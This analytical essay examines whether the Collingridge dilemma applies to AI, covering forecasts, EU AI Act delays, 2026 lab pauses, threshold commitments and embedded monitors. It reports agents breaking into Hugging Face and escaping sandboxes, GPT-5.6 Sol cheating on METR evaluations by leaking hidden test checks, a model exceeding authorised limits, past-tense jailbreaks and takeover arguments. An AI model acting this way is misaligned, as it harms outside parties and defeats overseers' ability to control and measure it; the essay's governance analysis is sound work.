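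Officials today have a much longer list of possible harms than the Edwardians had. Bengio and colleagues cover fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of human control, unemployment and the weakening of people's own judgement. They find robust evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but only modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for others. This is mainly ignorance in Croy's second sense, in which somebody has named the harm but doesn't yet have enough evidence to justify action.

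A long list can still be incomplete. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers got around some of this training by putting the requests in the past tense. An official probably wouldn't have thought to list that in advance. Bengio and colleagues conclude that tests before release can't anticipate every way a model might fail.

### How well have experts forecast AI?

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record on other questions) predicted how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the specialists gave the actual results probabilities of 21.4% for mathematics, 25% for general knowledge and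 43.5% for reading comprehension, while the superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

In a later survey, in November and December 2025, the institute asked about a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast was less far off than these percentages suggest. According to a comment under the post, GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems, and the leading earlier models had already solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

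A third forecast was nearly met within weeks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need for them. On 20 April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). For the forecast to be right, progress would have had to nearly stop for the rest of the year.

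Some forecasts have been accurate or too high. In a survey that the AI Futures Project helped run, respondents as a group were about right in their predictions of test scores for 2025, but they underestimated revenue growth. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that they overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

These results support the prediction horn less than they seem to. A forecaster who keeps erring in the same direction can adjust for it, which is the kind of learning Croy hoped for. More importantly, these forecasters were all assigning probabilities to outcomes that somebody had already written down. In the example of the official and her car, this is like misjudging the chance of severe dust, which tells us little about whether the list included lead. A test score also isn't a harm. The forecasts do show that an official who plans for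 the expected rate of progress may have less time than she thinks.

### Is AI already hard to change?

By the end of 2025, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, though the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Bengio and colleagues, who give these figures, say people have adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer.

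Companies have also announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Data centres of the largest kind had a total capacity of 36 gigawatts worldwide in 2024, and the median expert in the late-2025 survey expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. AI now has most of the signs of inflexibility that Collingridge looked for. The exception is a long lead time. Developers can train and release a new model within months, so they get operating experience much sooner than the builders of a nuclear power station do.

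However, the number of users is weak evidence of entrenchment. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites a survey in which about 40% of American adults said they used generative AI in 2024. Most used it so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The figures are old for this field, but the distinction between using AI and depending on it still matters. A hospital that has rebuilt its record-keeping around a model can't stop using it overnight, the way someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can.

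Bengio and colleagues offer better evidence when they describe how applications in healthcare, finance and education all rely on the same few models. A fault in one model can spread to every application built on it, and repairing the model can disrupt those applications too, so these models are entrenched in Collingridge's sense.

Some models also cannot be recalled because their developers have published the weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone can then download the model, run it and modify it. Researchers and poorer organisations benefit a great deal from this. But nobody can withdraw every copy or make every owner install a correction, and people who want to misuse the model can remove its safeguards. Websites that host the files can take them down, which stops casual users but not determined ones. In the earlier formula, the time $R$ needed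 to correct an error therefore has no upper limit, however quickly somebody detects the error.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and let customers use the models over the internet. A company that finds a fault in such a model can change it for everyone at once, whereas a car maker has to persuade each owner to visit a garage. In this respect, hosted AI is among the most corrigible technologies ever used on a large scale. But Bengio and colleagues put the best models with published weights less than a year behind the best private ones on prominent tests. The owner of a hosted model can restrict a dangerous ability that appears in it, but within about a year the same ability may appear in a published model that nobody can restrict.

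### Slow laws

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) presents the European Union's AI Act as a solution to the Collingridge dilemma. The Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" AI, such as systems for hiring. It also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a system under official supervision before they sell it, and the authorities can stop the test if serious problems arise. Sandboxes fit Collingridge's advice quite well, because officials gain experience while mistakes are still easy to correct.

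The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, over a year before ChatGPT existed. The main duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them just before the deadline. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Most of the duties will start more than six and a half years after the proposal.

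The Commission's stated reason for this delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. Many companies also wanted lighter rules. Entrenchment wasn't the cause, since the AI systems themselves were no harder to alter in 2026 than in 2021. The delay is an example of what legal scholars call the "pacing problem", in which lawmakers work more slowly than the technology changes. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate difficulty that makes Collingridge's worse. It also warns that detailed rules can fix early assumptions in law, which is a reason for lawmakers not to simply hurry.

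The same amending law banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. So lawmakers acted fairly quickly on an easily recognised harm and delayed precautions against less certain ones. The Edwardian authorities treated dust and lead in much the same way, although the European lawmakers had some idea of what they were delaying.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers themselves stopped work several times in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser.) OpenAI then paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code and reviewed the other work case by case.

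OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when Campus Technology published *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* on 26 August 2026. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

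In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. That month it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

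The September pause lasted 11 days. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* describes how OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a review of OpenAI's internal systems and reported further weaknesses they had found. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

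The pauses are evidence against a strong version of the control horn. Two leading companies stopped, although some people had argued that competition would make even a brief stop impossible. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research" and gave up, at least for the time being, a product it had planned to sell within weeks.

But almost all of this happened at the stage when Collingridge expected control to be easy. OpenAI paused the training of unreleased models, and the public had no chance to depend on GPT-6.1 Astra. To test the control horn properly, a company would have to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses were already using and that had no equally good replacement. The pauses were also short, and the company that paid for them decided when it was safe to resume. A company that can stop for two weeks might not be able to stop for two years, because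 its investors and competitors would have time to respond. And each pause came after somebody had noticed a problem, so the pauses show that $R$ can be short for a model in the laboratory, but not how long $D$ is.

### Speed, opacity and generality

Scholars who apply the dilemma to AI usually say that AI makes it worse. Eguiluz and colleagues attribute this to continuous deployment in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings, where people may recognise a problem only after significant harm. They warn that AI systems in public institutions can become too embedded to fix. But their examples include a more hopeful case, in which a Dutch court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a welfare fraud detection system the authorities had already deployed, violated human rights.

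Speed is the most common theme. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) began publishing interim updates to the *International AI Safety Report* because they thought the field was moving too quickly for a yearly report. In the year before the first update, the length of task that leading systems could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 18 minutes to over two hours. People are also adopting AI rapidly while its abilities change. Cars spread rapidly in their early years too, but a car of 1910 did roughly what a car of 1900 did.

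Opacity is a bigger problem for Collingridge's advice. He thought planners could judge flexibility from the system itself, and for a tram line they largely can. A model contains billions or trillions of numbers, and researchers often can't trace how a given input leads to a given output. An engineer can tell that her company can replace a hosted model within a day, but she can't tell by inspection what else the replacement will do differently.

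Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as before on standard tests. Anyone who made these adjustments to fix a model's cold manner would have introduced a worse fault without noticing. The bus company in the earlier example doesn't face this problem, because moving a bus route has no effect on the brakes. Quick changes to a model are therefore less useful than they appear, unless someone can also check the effects of each change.

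Checking a general-purpose model is harder than checking brakes, which have a known purpose. The model's developer can't test every use because it doesn't know everything that customers will use the model for. Sector regulators see only the uses in their own field, so when a harm is spread thinly over several fields, each regulator may mistake it for a minor problem confined to its own.

### Can people learn from their mistakes with AI?

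Everything so far assumes that people survive a mistake and can then correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deny this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train AI models instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose a model's goals precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a system built this way, if it were far more capable than people, would pursue goals nobody intended, overcome attempts to stop it, and kill everyone in the process.

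Developers can test their safety methods only on systems weak enough for people to switch off, but the methods then have to work at the first attempt on a system that people can't switch off. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can't reach to repair after launch, and point out that experienced teams have lost probes through small errors. They don't expect earlier warnings to help much. In their view, AI developers resemble alchemists more than chemists, and will respond to alarming behaviour in a weaker model by training away what is visible without understanding its cause. They want governments to agree on an international halt.

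Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have time to learn. They distinguish inventing a new AI method from building useful products, and both from adoption by organisations, which have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and routines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread just as gradually, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that nobody would give a system control over important decisions before it had proved reliable in less important ones, so people would discover its faults while they were still minor. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of harm, and they oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers.

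In the terms of the earlier formula, Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep $c(D+R)$, the loss from an error, within tolerable limits. Yudkowsky and Soares think that for one particular error there is no recovery, so the formula doesn't apply. A different calculation does. If each new generation of AI carries a probability $t$ of an error that nobody survives, the probability of surviving $n$ generations is

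$$(1-t)^n$$

If $t$ were 1%, a made-up figure, the chance of getting through 20 generations would be about 82%. Only lowering $t$ would raise that chance, and correcting ordinary errors faster doesn't lower it. Trial and error can lower $t$ only if the mistakes people survive teach them how to avoid one they wouldn't survive. Yudkowsky and Soares think the lessons won't carry over to a much more capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such a sudden jump in capability, and they doubt that a system could gain so much power before people had learned to control it.

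Parson thought regulators could catch up provided that nothing collapsed suddenly or suffered irreversible damage first. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether AI meets this condition, and the two sides ask for different exceptions to Collingridge's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares want a drastic restriction, a halt, because they predict extinction. Collingridge would have distrusted that prediction, and under a halt, as under any long ban, mistakes in the policy tend to stay hidden. But governments could lift a halt and could not undo an extinction, so anyone who gives the prediction a substantial probability has a Collingridgean reason to agree with Yudkowsky and Soares. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Collingridge's position, but their approach depends on errors coming to light early and on the people in charge responding.

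The events of 2026 are weak evidence against one assumption on each side of the debate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An agent in a laboratory can evidently affect outsiders before any customer has adopted it, so slow adoption doesn't protect people from every kind of harm. But OpenAI responded to the warning and repaired more than the one fault the agents had used.

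Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that these recoveries prove nothing, since their argument concerns a much more capable system. That answer is consistent, but it means that no number of successful recoveries could refute them until it was too late to matter. Researchers can test some parts of the argument sooner, such as whether a repair that works on one model still works on a more capable successor, and whether training away a bad behaviour removes its cause or only its outward signs.

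## Can commitments triggered by measured thresholds avoid the dilemma?

OpenAI and Anthropic improvised most of their pauses in 2026 after something had gone wrong. Under a threshold commitment, a developer promises in advance to take a stated precaution once a measured capability or risk reaches a stated level, and nobody has to forecast when that will happen.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model became able to help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) explains that it specified the nearer levels of safeguards in detail and left the later ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*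 quotes the original text as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind.

Holden Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), describes the general form of these commitments: if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place. A later paper by Karnofsky (2024) repeats the formula along with a promise to delay deployment if necessary. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's.

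A threshold commitment is a clever response to both halves of the dilemma. A measurement replaces the forecast, and the developer makes the painful decision early, before it has customers and revenue that depend on the model. But somebody still has to decide what to measure. An official in 1908 could have promised to restrict cars once dust reached a certain level, but keeping that promise would not have addressed the lead later added to petrol. So a threshold commitment can help with ignorance in Croy's second sense, where people have named a harm but lack the evidence to act, but it does nothing about harms that nobody has listed.

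Even for a named harm, the commitment works only if the measurement tracks the danger, the result comes early enough to act on, and the developer keeps the promise when doing so is expensive.

### How early the trigger has to be

Suppose a capability doubles every $d$ months, and up to $T$ months can pass between one test and action on the next. A model that scores just below the trigger at the first test will have grown by a factor of $2^{T/d}$ before any precaution takes effect. To be safe, the developer has to set the trigger no higher than

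$$2^{-T/d}$$

of the dangerous level. Take a developer who tests every three months and needs two more to put safeguards in place, so that $T$ is 5. (These numbers are only illustrative.) If the capability doubles every four months, it grows about 2.4-fold in that time, and the trigger must sit near 42% of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of seven months, it can sit at about 61%.

Both doubling times come from Anthropic's statement, reported in the Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, that the length of task models can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. If a developer had set the trigger at 61% and then failed to notice the acceleration, a model just under the trigger would reach the dangerous level in less than three months and be about 45% past it by the time the safeguards were ready.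 The developer therefore still needs to forecast the pace of progress, though not the harm, and forecasters have tended to underestimate that pace.

Anthropic has run into both parts of this calculation. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That is a reasonable trade, but it has a price. In the example above, $T$ would rise from 5 to 8, and the trigger would have to drop from 42% to 25%. (Anthropic also promised to test sooner if a model's effective computing power grew fourfold, which would shorten the wait for a fast-growing model.)

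The original policy also called for a sixfold buffer of further scaling between the models that passed a test and the level of concern. Anthropic found that in one domain its tests weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It relied on rough estimates instead and dropped the figure from the next version. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly. The formula above also depends on fairly smooth improvement, and no margin of this kind protects against a capability that jumps from well under the trigger to well over the dangerous level between two tests.

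### What the tests could tell

METR's 50% time horizon is probably the best-known measure of what AI models can do on their own. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It doesn't describe how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

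In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the secret tests were checking. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, but removed the data from several of the most informative long tasks.

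METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI that improves itself. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well have been right, but the trend is a forecast, and the scores came from the company whose commitment was at stake. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

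Even the most favourable of these results would require a very cautious trigger. The top of the first interval, 40 hours, is about three and a half times the estimate. To allow for an error that large, a developer would have to lower the trigger in the earlier example from 42% of the dangerous level to 12%. If the estimate then turned out to be correct, the precautions would have started about seven months earlier than necessary.

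Anthropic had similar trouble assessing biological risk. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

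The threshold for automating AI research has been harder still, because it isn't obvious what to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the version then in force, but admitted that the judgment relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. That month it replaced the threshold with one based on doubling the pace of AI progress. It clarified the wording in April, because readers could take "progress" to mean either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In July it revised the threshold again to address the case where AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats the threshold as not crossed in that case, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

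A developer can cope with ambiguous tests by reversing the burden of proof and taking the precaution unless it can show that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic did this when it adopted its third level of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes planning as though each new model could reach the company's High level of cyber capability. This approach works well while the precautions are easy to adopt, and Anthropic found the demands of its third level reasonable. It becomes harder later, when models pass every easy test and the developer can't rule out danger for any of them, so the threshold no longer separates one model from another. If the promised precaution is a long pause, the developer has to stop because of an inconclusive test or find a reason not to.

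### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI first published its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

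On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names two developments that made stronger safeguards urgent, the possible Critical rating and the break-in at Hugging Face. So in this case a threshold changed what a developer did before anyone had proved that the model had crossed it.

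On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that had become known more recently, and the model found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. When experts set it against a well-defended browser, it broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

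OpenAI released Astra that month. The Critical level allows release once OpenAI judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The company had trained Astra to refuse more attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks (91.5% in its tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol). OpenAI also added monitors that can stop a task and initially limited advanced cyber work to a group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity.

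Whether the warning came in time depends on the danger. OpenAI distinguishes between criminals misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions nobody asked for. The danger of misuse begins mainly at release, and OpenAI found the capability several weeks before that, which was enough time to add safeguards. The danger from the model's own actions begins as soon as the model exists and has access to tools. OpenAI had no lead time for that danger, since Astra may already have had Critical abilities inside the company's own systems by early August.

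The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that the threshold was also set too high. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at the time, and Astra wasn't involved, so less capable models were enough to attack an outside company. OpenAI believes that the safeguards then used in its products would have prevented the attack. If so, the company already had a suitable precaution but had not applied it to its own testing. In a later simulation based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. This is encouraging, though a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

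### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

A developer can have a clear, timely measurement and still decline to act on it. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which does not contain that commitment.

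Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It turned the more demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the intelligence services of powerful states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing a list of safety goals, which it calls a roadmap, and a report every three to six months on its models' risks.

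Its main argument is that if one company stops to improve its safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together. Instead, the tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and politicians had become more interested in growth and competitiveness than in safety. Some of the later safeguards may also be impossible for a single company to achieve. The research institute RAND describes its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a shorter explanation to Business Insider.

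Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a serious problem for threshold commitments in general. The developer usually does the measuring, and the harsher the promised precaution, the more it stands to lose from an honest measurement. When the tests are as ambiguous as those for biology, its staff could persuade themselves to discount a positive result without anyone lying.

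Critics were not persuaded. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Another said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. A third objection is that a company that can change its commitment at any time has not committed itself to anything, because it will rewrite the policy whenever its leaders think a pause is a bad idea. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now regard all such promises from AI companies as worthless.

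Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such commitments to work by leading to regulation, and that he would never have agreed to a policy that could change only in its details. His 2024 primer suggested an escape clause for a developer whose competitors ignored the rules, and Anthropic's policy also had one. According to Williams and Freund, the clause in the first version covered only an extreme emergency, while the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

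The escape clause weakens the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise but doesn't fully answer it, because the clause was in a footnote, while the opening summary of version 2.2 stated the pledge without mentioning competitors. Anthropic also concedes in version 3.4 that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and reckless rivals overtake it, "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the pledge before the pledge had been tested.

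Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, particularly because they think the roadmap and risk reports make Anthropic more transparent and help make up for the lost pledge. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old policy, and they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave a promise in place that it won't honour. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

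### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February without restoring the old pledge. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Under version 3.4, it promises to delay a model able to automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay would last only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk and it hasn't. Neither promise applies in a close race with careless competitors, where Collingridge would have expected the most pressure to carry on.

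Yet Anthropic has paused more since it dropped the pledge than it is known to have done before. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan 2026) links its summer pause to two incidents involving its models. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further delays. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days after training each such model before using it for research on later ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that he called the delays costly, and they came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares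 began trading.

These decisions are evidence that a company can restrain itself without a binding rule, but they don't support threshold commitments, since no capability threshold triggered them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how the company would come to realise that. A threshold was supposed to provide one by letting outsiders know in advance which result would make the company stop.

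Threshold commitments also conflict with Collingridge's advice to make decisions that are easy to reverse. That advice applies to rules about a young technology, because their writers know so little about it. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and operate on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, having decided that the level it had chosen didn't warrant them. That may have been a sensible correction, but repeated corrections can move thresholds a long way. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines the thresholds that people would have written in 2020, such as a model that deceives its developers or pretends to share their aims. It argues that models have already crossed or nearly crossed all of them, and that developers should honour the lines they would have drawn then. A commitment is useful because its maker can't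 easily take it back, so a developer that writes its own rules has to give up either some flexibility or some commitment.

The conflict is easier to manage if a regulator with no product to sell, rather than the developer, can move a badly placed threshold. So far, laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks but leave much of the content to the companies. Amodei now proposes legislation that includes mandatory testing and limits on the pace of development, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish its own policy framework on pace. Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that the tests or the risk reports will constrain companies. He expects that a determined company could get around a required risk report. A regulator that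 relied on such reports would also depend on measurements made under the developer's incentives.

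## Can a monitor inside a system establish that the system has changed?

A regulator who relies on a developer's risk reports learns about an AI system only from what the developer wrote down. Many monitors are in this position or a worse one. The three conditions for being embedded are being physically part of the system, reading only its internal record, and changing along with it. A monitor can meet any one of these without meeting the others.

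A thermometer inside a boiler is physically part of the heating system, but it responds to the water's temperature whatever the control panel displays. An accountant who checks a company's books from another city is outside the company, but she sees only its records, so she can't find a debt that the managers never entered. A steel ruler lying beside a steel rod is separate from the rod and measures it directly, but if the room warms up, both lengthen in the same proportion and the reading stays the same.

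A monitor inside a system can establish that the system has changed if the change alters something the monitor receives and doesn't also alter the monitor in a way that cancels the difference. Each condition can fail, and there is an impossibility argument for each failure, but none of these arguments shows that embedded monitors are useless.

### Observers who are part of what they observe

*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that an observer inside a system cannot distinguish all of the system's present states. The theorem holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or partly at random.

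Two later papers on quantum measurement, *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) and *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012), describe the framework behind the theorem. The state of the whole system includes the observer's state, and a "restriction" keeps only that part. If two states of the whole have the same restriction, the observer can't tell them apart. The 2008 paper adds that at least one such pair exists in every non-trivial case. In classical systems, such pairs exist because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways of varying) than the whole.

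This is a reconstruction of the classical proof. The observer can store what it finds out only in its own state, so to distinguish every state of the whole system, it would need a separate state of its own for each. But for any state of the whole system, changing something outside the observer while leaving the observer as it is produces a different state of the whole system with the same observer state, so the observer can't distinguish the two.

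This argument assumes that something outside the observer can vary while the observer stays the same. The argument would fail if a law of nature kept the observer perfectly matched to everything else at every moment. But real instruments take time to respond and sometimes don't respond at all, so the assumption is safe.

Imagine a system of three components, each either on or off. Component 1 is the monitor's indicator light. The system has $2^3 = 8$ possible states, but the light gives only two readings, so each reading is compatible with four states. If an engineer wires the light to copy component 2, the light will show every change in component 2 but won't respond to component 3. If she wires it to component 3 instead, she will miss changes in component 2. She could add a second light to follow both, but the system would then have four components and sixteen possible states, and neither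 light would show whether the other was working.

*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) uses a diagonal argument to show that no observer can perfectly observe their own state. A diagonal argument constructs something that differs from every item on a list. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) applies the same technique to measurements that disturb what they measure. If measuring a property always changed it, the result would be out of date as soon as the observer had it.

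Svozil concedes that in classical physics this disturbance could in principle be arbitrarily small, although quantum mechanics sets a minimum. A battery gauge uses some of the charge it measures, but too little to matter. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original unchanged. Physical disturbance is therefore a minor problem for people who monitor AI, though a model may separately behave differently because it recognises a test.

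More encouragingly, Svozil also shows that a system that can run any computer program can contain a complete description of itself, much as a program can print its own code. This is compatible with Breuer's theorem because the code stays fixed, while the system's present state includes all the values that change as the code runs.

### Detecting a change takes less than full self-knowledge

A monitor rarely has to distinguish all the states of a system. To detect a transition, it only has to distinguish the states before from the states after. Let $B$ be the set of states the system might be in before the transition, $A$ the set it might be in afterwards, and $r(s)$ the monitor's reading in state $s$. One reading is always enough to tell whether the transition has happened if, and only if,

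$$r(B) \cap r(A) = \varnothing$$

which means that no reading occurs both before and after. If the transition consists of component 2 switching on, the light wired to it is off in every earlier state and on in every later one. It detects the transition perfectly, even though it can't distinguish most of the system's states from each other. If the transition consists of component 3 switching on, and component 2 can be on or off at any time, both readings occur before and after. The engineer can watch the light for as long as she likes without finding out.

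A monitor can detect a change in a system from a small number of readings. For example, a developer can compute a hash of a model's weights file, a short number that serves as the file's fingerprint. A common type of hash is 256 binary digits long, while the file may have trillions, so enormous numbers of different files must share each hash. Yet the chance that an accidental change to the file leaves the hash the same is about one in $2^{256}$, or roughly one in $10^{77}$. By comparing hashes, the developer is practically certain to detect such a change, even though the hash can't be used to reconstruct any of the file.

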